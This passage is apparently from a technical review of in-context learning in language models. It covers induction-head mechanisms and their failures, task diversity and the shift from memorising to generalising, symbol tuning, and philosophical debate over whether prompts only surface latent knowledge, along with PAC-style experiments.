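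Disabling the same six heads also lowered accuracy when the prompt shifted the letters of multiple-choice answers by one or used a Caesar cipher with a shift of 2. Accuracy did not fall to zero on either task, so other heads must also contribute. One mechanism shifted numbers, answer options and letters, which is good evidence for a latent procedure. It is weaker evidence that a model can learn any mapping, because a constant shift is a very regular rule. With a random permutation of the alphabet, a model would have to look up each letter separately.

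Fang and colleagues' layer analysis in *ICL CIPHERS* suggests the same thing but doesn't identify the heads involved. The traced circuits also come from models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit doesn't explain everything the model does on the task.

### Where the mechanisms break down

A strong prior makes these mechanisms less reliable. Gemma 2 was right 33% of the time with four off-by-one examples and 86% of the time with sixteen. Every example followed the new rule, and a person might notice the pattern after two or three.

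Patterns in the prompt can also mislead a model. Olsson and colleagues tracked their models' predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* during training. As induction heads formed, the models got better at completing the repeated name "Dursley" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The same problem arises with words such as "the", which have many different successors in a long text, so a head has to match more than the last token to choose among them.

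Rules with conditions are harder than simple shifts. Ye and colleagues gave Gemma 2 sums in base 8, a number system without the digits 8 and 9. The model could apparently start from the ordinary sum and correct it, but the correction depends on the last digits:

| Last digits add up to | Example in base 8 | Correction to the ordinary sum | Correctly adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60+16=76 | none | 93% |
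| 8 or 9 | 13+35=50 | both digits | 16% |
| 10 or more | 25+16=43 | last digit only | 14% |

After 32 examples, the model usually left the ordinary sum unchanged, even when that sum needed correcting. It had some ability to add two, but seldom detected when the correction applied. A test that mixed all three kinds of sum could hide this failure, because many answers are the same in both number systems.

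A model can also build a good representation of something in its prompt and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed common words at random on a grid, for instance 16 words in four rows and four columns. The prompt contained only a long walk across the grid, in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. There are about 21 trillion ways to place 16 words on such a grid, so the model had to infer the layout from the walk.

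The researchers tested four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights. As the walk continued, the activations for neighbouring words generally became more similar, and distances between activations began to reflect distances on the grid. When the models only had to continue the walk, they reliably chose a neighbouring word. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and the answer had to come in the model's reply, after a few formatting tokens. The activations reflected the grid just as well in both cases, and extending the walk did not solve the problem.

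In a harder task, the prompt followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it. The models were right only about 40% of the time on the four-by-four grid, and they mostly did worse on other layouts. They did much better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, and some exceeded 75% on the four-by-four grid. They could therefore often infer the rule, but had trouble applying it to a layout they had worked out from the walk. When the words appeared again in the examples, the models' activations reflected the grid less accurately than during the walk.

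Finding a new mapping in a model's activations shows that the model has extracted it from the prompt, but the model may still be unable to apply it a few lines later.

Long prompts can make this harder. For some combinations of model and layout, Lepori and colleagues found that the representation of the grid formed early and then deteriorated as the walk went on. This may be related to the Kalamang results, in which Gemini translated better with a few relevant sentence pairs than with all the pairs in the book, but nobody has traced that drop in quality to particular heads.

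Lepori and colleagues also gave the harder task to leading commercial models that reason in writing. These models had some success but were not reliable. Written reasoning could help because a model can write out each word's position and then refer to that text, much as the open models did better with a list of coordinates. Developers don't publish the commercial models' weights, so outside researchers can't check whether the activations work in the same way.

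## How training produces the ability to learn from a prompt

A language model learns to look up earlier tokens and to fit a function to its demonstrations through training, without anyone programming it to do so. Brown and colleagues describe training as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner loop. To find out how the outer loop produces the inner one, researchers train small networks from scratch on tasks they generate themselves, so they know exactly which tasks the training included.

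### Two loops

Suppose every training prompt is a list of input-output pairs that follow one rule, and the rule changes from prompt to prompt. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, write the quantity that training minimises as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\sum_{j} \ell\big(f_\theta(D_{1:j-1}, x_j),\, y_j\big)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the weights, *D* is a list of pairs that follow one rule, and *D*<sub>1:*j*−1</sub> is the part of the list before pair *j*. *f*<sub>θ</sub> is the network's answer to the input *x<sub>j</sub>*, and ℓ is the penalty if that answer differs from *y<sub>j</sub>*. The outer loop changes θ to lower the average penalty over many rules. The inner loop is the sum over *j*, in which the weights stay the same while the number of earlier pairs grows. Kirsch and colleagues call the network a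 learning algorithm if its answers improve as the list gets longer.

The formula doesn't force a network to learn from its prompt, because the network could memorise the rules instead. Which strategy works better depends on how many rules there are. For example, the key to a cipher that permutes ten symbols contains 21.8 bits. Storing 100 keys takes 2,180 bits and storing 8,192 takes about 179,000, but a procedure for looking up entries in the prompt takes the same space for any number of keys. If the experimenter draws a new key for every prompt, memorising is almost useless. A network that had stored 8,192 of the 3.6 million possible keys would have the new key stored only about 0.2% of the time.

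However, if training reuses a fixed set of keys, a network with enough capacity can get a lower penalty by memorising them than by only looking up entries in the prompt. Of 8,192 stored keys, about 819 match the first entry in the prompt, and about 91 match the first two. After five entries, usually only the right key still matches, so the network can predict all ten entries, while a lookup procedure can give only the five it has read.

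### From memorising to learning

Kirsch and colleagues created many tasks from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each task, they chose a new random way to mix the pixels of every image and shuffled the ten labels, so a 3 might look like noise and have the label 7. They first trained a network that saw only one image at a time and so could not learn from examples in a prompt. The number of tasks it could master grew only in proportion to its size, as expected if it was memorising them. They then trained transformers that read a sequence of labelled images. Large enough transformers did not have this limit once the training included at least 2<sup>13</sup> (8,192) tasks.

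The transformers went through three phases as the number of training tasks increased. With few tasks, the network memorised them all, and its accuracy didn't improve during a prompt. With more tasks, accuracy did improve during the prompt, but only on tasks from training, so the network was using the examples to identify which of those tasks it had been given. With the most tasks, accuracy also improved on new ones, including tasks made from pictures of clothing when the network had trained only on digits. The design and training objective were the same throughout, so the number of training tasks determined whether the network only recognised tasks from training or could also learn new ones.

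The general procedure was about as good as a conventional one. After 99 labelled examples, a transformer trained on scrambled digits classified 73.7% of digits, 62.2% of clothing and 53.4% of Japanese characters correctly. A network that learned from the same examples by gradient descent, changing its weights after each one, scored 70.3%, 50.8% and 37.9%. But on a set of small colour photographs the transformer scored only 19.4%, where guessing would give 10%. When Kirsch and colleagues first passed the photographs through a network trained on a large photograph collection, accuracy rose to about 45%. A general learning procedure can apparently be of little use without prior knowledge suited to the data.

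The procedure also took time to appear. In one run, performance barely changed for about 35,000 training steps and then improved abruptly. Adding tasks lengthened this plateau, and some networks trained on very many tasks had still not left it when training ended. The plateau disappeared when Kirsch and colleagues used the same label permutation for part of the training data. The network first memorised that permutation and then learned the general procedure. They suspect that language also contains many easy parts that help training in this way.

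Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used a task for which they could calculate exactly how an ideal memoriser and an ideal learner would answer. Each prompt gave up to 16 examples of a linear function with eight weights, with some random noise added to the outputs. The functions in training came from a fixed set of *M*. An ideal memoriser assumes that the function is one of these *M* and averages their weights *w*<sup>(*i*)</sup> according to how well each fits the prompt:

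$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

The squared error of function *i* on the examples is *E<sub>i</sub>*, and σ² is the variance of the noise. An ideal learner that expects any function uses ridge regression, which fits the weights directly to the examples with a slight pull towards zero. For a function with a single weight, this gives

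$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sum_j x_j^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the only functions in training were *y* = *x* and *y* = 3*x*, and a prompt gives the examples 1 → 5 and 2 → 10. With a noise variance of 0.25, the memoriser gives almost all its weight to *y* = 3*x* and predicts 9 for an input of 3. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 25/5.25, or about 4.76, and predicts 14.3, close to the correct 15. More examples bring ridge regression closer to 15, but the memoriser's prediction never exceeds 9.

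With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the ideal memoriser, doing as well as possible on those functions and badly on new ones. As the number grew, its answers moved towards those of ridge regression. The clearest change came between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Longer training on the same functions made the network more of a memoriser below this threshold, but above it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training error. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 functions.

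Three results suggest that the network's success on new functions was not just due to their closeness to training functions. When Raventós and colleagues increased the number of weights in each function from 8 to 32, the threshold rose only from about 2<sup>14</sup> to 2<sup>16</sup>, while the number of functions needed to cover all possibilities grows exponentially. The network also did better on new functions than a memoriser that allowed for small deviations from the training functions. Above the threshold, it matched ridge regression even on functions halfway between two from training.

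### Fit and complexity

The ideal memoriser is also what Bayes' rule prescribes for someone who expects only the functions in the training set. Raventós and colleagues therefore concluded that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, argue that the result is Bayesian after all if one also counts a preference for simple strategies. They trained transformers on regression, on classification and on predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. In all three settings, the networks' answers were close to a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising strategy, with weights given by

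$$\log\frac{p(\text{memorising})}{p(\text{generalising})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}(L_G - L_M) - (K_M^{\,\beta} - K_G^{\,\beta})\log 2.$$

*N* is the number of training steps, and *L<sub>G</sub>* and *L<sub>M</sub>* are the two strategies' average errors on the training tasks. *K<sub>G</sub>* and *K<sub>M</sub>* measure the strategies' complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each strategy needs. They fitted α, β and γ to the networks' behaviour. The first term on the right has the same form as the one in Bigelow and colleagues' formula for reversed labels, with training steps in place of demonstrations.

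Early in training, *N* is small and the complexity term dominates, so the network starts with the simpler strategy. This is the general procedure, because the memoriser has to store every task. But the memoriser fits the training tasks better, and this advantage counts for more with every step, so a network can learn the general procedure first and lose it later. Adding tasks delays the change, because it makes the memoriser more complex and often reduces its advantage in fit. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term while the advantage in fit stayed the same would quadruple the number of steps before memorising took over. With enough tasks, the network could keep the general procedure for any practical length of training.

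In regression, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the networks' answers, and in classification its average agreement with them was 0.92 out of 1. It also worked for combinations of training length and task number that the researchers had not used for fitting. Wider networks memorised more, which appeared in the formula as a smaller penalty for complexity. In the urn experiments, networks with many training tasks still drifted slowly towards memorising, which contradicts Raventós and colleagues and suggests that a high number of tasks may only delay memorisation.

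The account covers small networks that choose between two strategies, and the fitted formula predicts their answers only on training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that compressed file size is a rough measure of how hard a strategy is for a transformer to carry out.

### What text has in common with these tasks

In these experiments, the researchers designed the training so that learning from the prompt would help. Ordinary text doesn't have a new key for every document, and most words keep their meanings. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for features of ordinary text that could still produce the ability. One candidate is burstiness, the tendency of an item to occur several times close together. A surname that is rare in English as a whole may occur ten times in one news story, and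 a reader who remembers its first occurrence can predict the later ones.

In one experiment, transformers were trained on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each training prompt consisted of eight labelled images and a ninth without a label. Each character had the same label throughout training, so a network could memorise the labels and ignore the first eight images. In some prompts, called bursty, the character in the ninth image appeared three times among the first eight. A second character also appeared three times, so that choosing the most frequent label would not work. The other prompts contained random characters.

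One test gave the network four examples each of two characters that were missing from its training, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned to the characters at random, so the network could succeed only by using the prompt. Another test asked for the label of a character from training that did not appear among the examples, so the network had to rely on its weights. As the share of bursty prompts rose, the networks did better on the first test and worse on the second. Raising the number of characters in training from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did raising it to 12,800 by rotating and mirroring the images. Learning from the prompt required both burstiness and a large number of characters.

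Giving each character several labels, but using only one of them within a prompt, also helped. Words with several meanings behave similarly, since a text about rivers usually uses only one meaning of "bank". In some runs, the ability to learn from the prompt weakened with further training as the network memorised more labels, the same order of events as in Wurgaft and colleagues' account.

Language models both memorise training data and learn from their prompts. Chan and colleagues got one network to do both by making some characters far more common than others in its training data. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the item at rank *x* is proportional to 1/*x<sup>a</sup>*. If *a* is 1 and there are 12,800 characters, the ten most common account for about 29% of all occurrences and the rarer half for only 7%. Networks trained on this distribution memorised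 the common characters and could still learn new ones from the prompt. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow Zipf's law, with *a* close to 1. This similarity may help explain why language models can do both, but the best value of *a* may depend on the details of training, and these experiments used images.

The type of network mattered too. Recurrent networks, which carry forward a summary of what they have read, never beat chance on the new characters, although they were as large as the transformers. Kirsch and colleagues offer an explanation. They found that success depended mainly on how much information a network could keep while reading, and that different types of network performed similarly when they could keep the same amount. A transformer keeps vectors for every earlier position, so it can keep far more information than a recurrent network with the same number of weights.

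### Training the skill directly

Developers can also train an existing language model to rely more on its prompt. Wei, Hou and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-PaLM models on 22 classification datasets (*Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, 2023). They removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, words and character strings from a pool of about 30,000, so a model could learn what a label meant only from the examples in its prompt. They then tested the models on 11 other datasets, with labels that this training had not used. The table gives average accuracy before and after symbol tuning. Guessing would give 42.4%.

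| Model size (weights) | Usual labels, with instructions | Symbols, with instructions | Symbols, no instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9 → 57.6 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| 62 billion | 74.3 → 75.5 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 540 billion | 82.2 → 84.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

All three models got better at using symbols, and the two larger ones did no worse with ordinary labels. The smallest scored 6.3 points lower with them, possibly because the training weakened what it had already learned about the labels.

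The models also improved on reversed labels, which the training had not included. In this test, unlike the ones described earlier, a high score means that a model followed the reversal. Average scores rose by 26.5 points for the smallest model and 34.0 for the largest. Before symbol tuning, the models had mostly kept giving the usual labels and scored far below chance, so the increase brought them only to about chance on average, though they did much better on some datasets. PaLM models without any fine-tuning did about as well or slightly worse. Symbol tuning therefore seems largely to have restored an ability that instruction training had suppressed.

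The results on other kinds of rules are better evidence of a general skill. The models had to infer an operation, such as removing the last element of a list or swapping the 0s and 1s in a string, from a few examples. The training contained only classification of ordinary text, yet the smallest model gained 18.2 points on lists and 15.3 on strings. The largest gained 3.6 and 4.7.

Šnajdr and colleagues similarly trained models to translate with reference material. Their training data, which contained no Kalamang, covered translation between English and seven languages described in grammar books, and from four varieties of Romansh into German. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and training made those with above-average chrF scores more likely. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on the reference translations. The table gives the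 chrF scores of the Qwen model with 4 billion weights when it translated from English into five languages that were in neither training set, with reference material in the prompt.

| Language | Original model | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalamang | 25.6 | 28.6 | 34.6 |
| Dinka | 16.1 | 5.1 | 22.9 |
| Wolof | 15.1 | 4.8 | 22.5 |
| Guarani | 17.3 | 6.4 | 26.8 |
| Kachin | 17.7 | 1.3 | 27.2 |
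| Average | 18.3 | 9.2 | 26.8 |
| Average without the material | 13.4 | 13.6 | 11.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised scores on all five languages, while fine-tuning raised only the Kalamang score and halved the average across the five. The paper's average doesn't show this drop because it also includes two Romansh scores, one for the varieties in the training data and one for two related varieties, and fine-tuning did best on both. With those scores included, the fine-tuned model averages 23.0 and the original model 22.6.

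The last row is the best evidence about what the model learned. Without the reference material, reinforcement learning gave no advantage on average, so the model had become better at using the material, not just better at these languages or at producing answers in the required format. The fine-tuned model scored lower with the material than without it. For the sentence "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold", the fine-tuned model wrote "Rustam wants to wash his hands", and the model trained with reinforcement learning wrote "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold."

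Practice with reference material accounts for most of the gain on Kalamang. A model trained by reinforcement learning without the material scored about 28 when given it in the test, compared with 34.6 for the model that had practised with it. The comparison with fine-tuning is less clear-cut, because reinforcement learning let the model reason in writing before it translated, whereas fine-tuning trained it only on finished translations. The researchers also used chrF as both the reward and the test, and had no people judge the translations. Even so, a smaller Llama model showed the same pattern, averaging 14.1 originally, 8.7 after fine-tuning and 23.9 after reinforcement learning.

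### Where the procedure stops working

A procedure that works on new tasks may still depend on how closely they resemble the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested this with linear functions of ten inputs. The weights of each function formed a vector of length 1, so the functions differed only in the direction of that vector. In training, every direction was within a certain angle of a chosen one. An angle of 180° would include all directions.

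When the angle was less than about 120°, the networks did well on new functions from the training region and worse outside it. Beyond about 120°, they did about equally well in every direction, including those almost opposite the centre of the region. The threshold rose to about 135° when the outputs were noisy or when the task was classification. Adding layers to the network did not change the threshold.

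On this task, the networks learned functions outside the training region only once that region covered most of the possibilities. The threshold was about 120° in both three and ten dimensions. Directions within 120° of a given one make up 75% of all directions in three dimensions and 94% in ten.

Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training functions, up to 2,048. Networks trained on many functions from a narrow region could learn new functions from that region but not from others. Training on many functions is therefore not enough if they are all alike. The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found applies to new functions from the same distribution as the training functions, and that distribution covered every direction. When the prompt contained only a few examples, however, the narrowly trained networks were more accurate within their region than a standard method that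 assumes nothing about the function.

A network can also do poorly on new combinations of familiar parts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained one on multiples of five functions, including sin *x*, cos *x* and sin 2*x*. After more than 30 examples in the prompt, its average squared error was about 0.00002 on such multiples but 0.05 on weighted sums of the functions, where random guessing would have given 0.16. A second network, trained with sums of sin *x* and sin 2*x* in place of the fifth function, could learn most of the other types of sum, and its average error on sums was 0.0015.

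Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, which had already trained on a vast amount of text, on the single functions and repeated the test. It also had trouble with the sums, so extensive pretraining alone did not provide the missing step. The experiment fed numbers directly into the network instead of writing them as text, so it does not show how the model would handle the same problem in words.

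For tasks in ordinary language, researchers cannot yet predict where the limit lies. Goddard and colleagues could measure the distance between two linear functions as an angle, but researchers have no agreed way to measure the distance between two grammars or two legal systems. Raventós and colleagues add that it is unclear even how to divide a collection of text into tasks. Marmonier and colleagues learned only by testing that a model trained to apply enciphered French grammar could not do the same with Latin.

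## Whether new information settles the dispute

People can accept the results with random keys and still disagree about whether prompting only brings out what is already in a model's weights. The disagreement depends on whether "what is already in the weights" refers to the information in an answer or to the procedure that produced it.

### The argument from novelty

The case against this belief has six steps:

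1. An experimenter draws a key at random after training has ended, without consulting the weights. The key is therefore independent of the weights.
2. Nobody could predict the key from the weights, so they contain no latent information about it.
3. Over many draws, the model answers questions that depend on the key correctly more often than guessing would allow.
4. The model has no other source of information, so it must have got its information about the key from the prompt.
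5. If prompting only surfaced latent content, the model would have done no better than guessing.
6. Therefore, prompting does more than surface latent content.

The argument succeeds if "latent content" means latent information, and one clear case is enough.

But a trivial program would pass the same test. Suppose a program prints whatever number follows the word "code" in its input. If an experimenter puts a random 20-digit number after that word, the program prints it. The chance of guessing the number is 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>, so the information must have come from the input. But the program has not acquired a new skill, because its programmer wrote the whole procedure in advance, and using a longer number would not change that.

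The argument from novelty therefore does not show where a model's procedure came from. To test this, an experimenter could draw a procedure at random as well, such as a short computer program. But the prompt would then have to describe the program or give examples of what it does, and the model would need another procedure to use them. A model with no procedure for using its prompt would learn nothing from it, so no experiment can show that a model got everything from the prompt.

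### Selecting from what the model can represent

The Bayesian account of in-context learning offers a stronger reply to the argument. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, were the first to interpret in-context learning this way, according to a survey called *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023). They assumed that each training document has a hidden concept, which determines what tends to follow what. In a short biography, for example, a name comes first, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the rest of a document, a model has to infer its concept from the beginning. It can do the same with a prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian" and then names Marie Curie. With θ for a concept, the model's prediction is

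$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta.$$

The overall prediction averages the predictions under each concept, weighting each by how probable the concept is given the prompt. Further examples shift the weight towards the concept that fits them best.

Xie and colleagues proved that an idealised model's predictions approach the best possible as the number of examples in its prompt grows. Prompts make jumps that are rare in ordinary text, such as going from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", which a biography hardly ever does. The proof therefore requires each example to provide more evidence about the concept than these jumps obscure. The researchers also trained small transformers and recurrent networks on artificial documents with hidden concepts. Both kinds of network learned from prompts, and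 this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training data.

The proof assumes that the prompt's concept belongs to the family of concepts behind the training documents. Under Bayes' rule, a concept with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the prompt contains. A model that follows Bayes' rule can therefore learn only mappings that its prior already includes.

A prior can cover every random cipher key, even though no training set could contain all the permutations of the alphabet, because one short description, "each symbol stands for exactly one symbol and no two share a code", gives every permutation some probability. With ten symbols, a learner with this prior starts with 3,628,800 equally likely keys. The first entry in the prompt leaves 362,880 of them, the fifth leaves 120 and the ninth leaves one. The prompt supplied all 21.8 bits needed to identify the key,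 but the learner never needed a key that its prior had excluded. On this view, the argument from novelty is right that the prompt supplied new information, but the model only selected one of the mappings it could already represent.

This view has some experimental support. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a GPT-2 model on mathematical functions unlike those in its training. They found that it could perform poorly on them, and concluded that in-context learning selects a function from the range that pretraining provides. However, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* also cites work in which transformers generalised to classes of functions that were not in their pretraining.

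The mathematical proofs can't settle whether real language models only select from what they learned in training, because the proofs assume that training covered the task. Xie and colleagues assume that the right concept is already available, and Wies and colleagues proved their result for tasks that belong to the pretraining mixture.

### Fodor's argument about concepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar argument about people, starting in 1975. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) traces it through three versions. Suppose a psychologist calls some objects "daxes", and a learner has to work out which ones. The learner might guess that a dax is anything small or red and check this guess against examples. But to make the guess, the learner must already be able to think of things as small or red. The examples only change how strongly the learner believes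 that this is what "dax" means. Fodor called this process belief fixation and denied that it was concept learning.

In 1975, Fodor concluded that nobody can learn a language that expresses more than the one they already think in. In 1981, he added that most concepts with their own word, such as *carburettor*, can't be defined in simpler terms, so people can't build them out of other concepts. He inferred that these concepts must be innate and that experience only triggers them. In 2008, he extended the argument to concepts that clearly have parts, such as *green or triangular*. Cowie notes in *Mad Dog Nativism* that Fodor had retracted the extreme view in a 1998 book, although his arguments remained unanswered.

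Fodor's stock of hypotheses corresponds to Xie and colleagues' family of concepts. In both, evidence changes only how probable each member is. The 2013 blog post *Fodor on concepts* defends his argument, reducing it to the principle that induction requires a hypothesis space, and treats that principle as beyond dispute.

Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, found the earlier replies to Fodor inadequate, mainly because they stayed too close to his framing of the problem. In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) pointed out that people learn by memorising things and from what others tell them, as well as by testing hypotheses. This reply suits prompts that define a word or state a rule, because the model doesn't have to guess the definition or rule.

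Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, argues that learners can acquire new basic concepts without constructing them from old ones. In one of Carey's examples, children learn to recite the counting words before they know what the words mean, and then connect them by analogy with small groups of objects. The philosopher Georges Rey objected that children who can do this must have been able to express number concepts all along.

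In *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo*, Deigan (2023) rejects Fodor's assumption that anyone who does something has the ability to do it. A beginner at darts may hit the bull's-eye once by luck. Likewise, a learner that generates hypotheses at random may come up with one it could not produce reliably, and then keep it. This reply only works for learners that rely on chance. It doesn't help with a model that calculates the probabilities of two labels, because that calculation has no random step.

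Rule and Piantadosi accept that learning can't increase what people are able to express in principle, since they regard the human mind as a general-purpose computer that can already express any computation. But they note that real minds have limited memory. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at a time, so it can't express a concept made of six. If it learns two groups of three symbols and gives each group a name, it can express the six-symbol concept with two names. A language model that writes down an intermediate result could benefit in a similar way, because it can start its next step from that result.

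### If everything is latent

A definition of "latent" that includes every mapping a system could represent is too broad to be useful. By this definition, a Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code, already contained every program later written for it, and programmers merely surfaced them. Carey makes the same complaint about the claim that people possess every concept they could ever acquire, calling it "unproblematic, but empty". Nobody denies that people could develop the concepts they end up with.

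Under the definition, training would also count as surfacing. Rule and Piantadosi point out that a neural network's structure determines in advance which weights it could have, and training only chooses among them. An untrained network together with its training algorithm would then contain every skill that training could produce. The claim that prompting only surfaces what training put into the weights depends on a contrast between prompting and training, so a definition that removes this contrast can't support the claim.

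Alan Turing discussed a version of this puzzle in 1950. He asked how a machine could learn if fixed rules determine its reaction to anything that might happen to it. He answered that learning changes a lesser kind of rule, with "only an ephemeral validity". In a language model, the weights are like the fixed rules, while the activations hold what the model has taken from its current prompt.

Some claims about what is latent in a network are informative, however. One is that training left the weights with a procedure for inferring rules, which is true of only some networks. A Python interpreter can run a program that someone has written out in full, but it can't infer the program from a few inputs and outputs. An untrained network with fixed weights can't do this either, but some trained networks can when the rule is simple.

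Rule and Piantadosi use a test from the philosopher David Chalmers to identify disputes that are merely about words. The test is to ban the disputed term and see what disagreement remains. Without the words "latent" and "learn", both sides can agree that the key was not in the weights, and that something in the weights turned the demonstrations into answers. They can still disagree about how much a model needs from its prompt and which tasks it cannot do, but experiments can answer those questions.

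### How much the prompt has to supply

Rule and Piantadosi propose measuring how far a person possesses a concept, instead of asking whether they do. *T*(*c*) is the information needed to specify a concept *c* completely, and *R*(*c*) is the information that a particular learner has to extract from the environment to arrive at it. The difference is what the learner already had:

$$\text{degree of possession of } c = T(c) - R(c)$$

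They illustrate this with word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which they estimate at 587,000 bits. Some have unlabelled buttons that each insert part of the book, so the user has to press them in the right order.

| Word processor | Bits from the user | Share already in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | 587,000 | about 0% |
| A button for each of 4,850 sentences | 52,400 | 91% |
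| A button for each of 19 chapters | 57 | over 99.9% |
| One button for the whole book | almost none | almost 100% |

Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits for the sentence buttons, but they seem to have used a natural logarithm. The base-2 logarithm, which they used for the chapters, gives about 52,400. All four programs have the same range, because each can produce any text, but they differ greatly in how much of *The Hobbit* they already contain. A range that includes a mapping is therefore weak evidence that the mapping was already there in any useful sense.

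A model given a random permutation of the alphabet needs all 88.4 bits of the key from its prompt, so it had none of the key beforehand. If a coin toss decides whether two labels are reversed, the prompt only has to supply one bit, because the model already has the rest of the skill. *R* can also be larger than *T*, which Rule and Piantadosi call anti-possession. They suggest that relativity is a mild case for people, whose ordinary ideas of time and space make it harder to learn. Reversed labels were arguably another case for the largest version of GPT-3, which still performed at chance after 32 demonstrations.

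The measure is hard to apply outside such simple cases. The value of *T* depends partly on the language used to write the specification, and nobody has calculated it for something like the grammar of Kalamang.

Researchers can more easily count the examples a model needs, but a small number doesn't show that the model chose from a short list of known tasks. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* cites a bound of log(*N*)/τ on the error of an idealised model that is a mixture of *N* components, where τ is the length of the context. Choosing among a million components therefore needs only twice as much context as choosing among a thousand.

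It is more informative to compare the model with an ideal learner, which needs to see nine entries of a random ten-symbol key to work out the whole key. A model that reliably gives the whole key after five entries must have had other information about it, while a model that needs 30 is not using all the information in its prompt.

A model may learn one kind of rule efficiently and still be unable to learn another. GPT-4o-mini, for example, could not learn Latin grammar after it was trained on enciphered French. Researchers therefore also have to test what kinds of rules a procedure can learn.

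### De Wynter's definition and experiments

De Wynter tested this after first asking whether in-context learning fits a mathematical definition of learning. The definition comes from a theory known as "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. Suppose an unknown rule sorts items into two classes. A learner *f* sees labelled examples from one distribution and then has to classify a set *E* of new items, which may come from another. It has learned the rule if

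$$\Pr[\text{error}(f, E) \le \epsilon] \ge 1 - \delta$$

for every distribution of new items. Here ε is the largest acceptable share of mistakes, and δ is the largest acceptable probability of exceeding it. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the learner must classify at least 90% of the items correctly on at least 95% of test sets.

The definition places no conditions on how the learner works. A language model with examples in its prompt is a function that classifies the next item, so it can qualify as a learner even though its weights stay the same. But the definition doesn't separate task learning from task recognition, since a model that recognised the rule from its training could also qualify.

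This version of PAC learning is stricter than the original, though de Wynter describes it as a mere rewording. Ordinary PAC learning only requires a learner to succeed on new items from the same distribution as the examples, so a learner can meet that standard and fail this one.

The experiments used GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5, all released in 2023 or 2024. Each model made 1.89 million predictions across nine tasks, with up to 100 examples in the prompt. Programs generated the items, mostly from digits or arbitrary symbols, so that knowledge of ordinary language would help as little as possible. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled about 5% of the items, so even a perfect learner could reach only roughly 95% accuracy.

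The table shows seven of the tasks. Each average is taken across models, using the kind of prompt and number of examples that worked best on that task. The last column gives the best result from conventional machine-learning methods, such as decision trees, where de Wynter tested them.

| Task | Average of models | Best model | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a string contain *abcabb*? | 94% | 96% | 87% |
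| Is a vending machine's final balance right? | 81% | 94% | 84% |
| Does a binary string have an even number of zeros? | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Do these stack operations give this result? | 73% | 92% | 72% |
| Do these moves lead through a maze? | 63% | 70% | not tested |
| Is one string the reverse of another? | 61% | 77% | 72% |
| What is the vending machine's final balance? | 16% | 20% | not tested |

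The models did far better at finding *abcabb* than at checking paths through a maze, although de Wynter classes both tasks as solvable by a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads its input once with a fixed amount of memory. Conventional methods beat the models' average on three of the five tasks that both were tested on. But the conventional methods were trained on 2,000 items, while the prompts contained at most 100 examples.

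The models usually needed 50 to 100 examples to reach their best average results. Replacing the instructions with random words lowered accuracy when there were few examples, but with enough of them the models came close to their usual results. They could therefore get much of what they needed from the examples alone.

De Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as mistakes, so some of the gains from more examples had little to do with the task itself. On a task about completing a path through a maze, the models' average accuracy rose from 9% with two examples and no instructions to 77% with 100 examples. The 9% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so much of the improvement probably came from learning the format.

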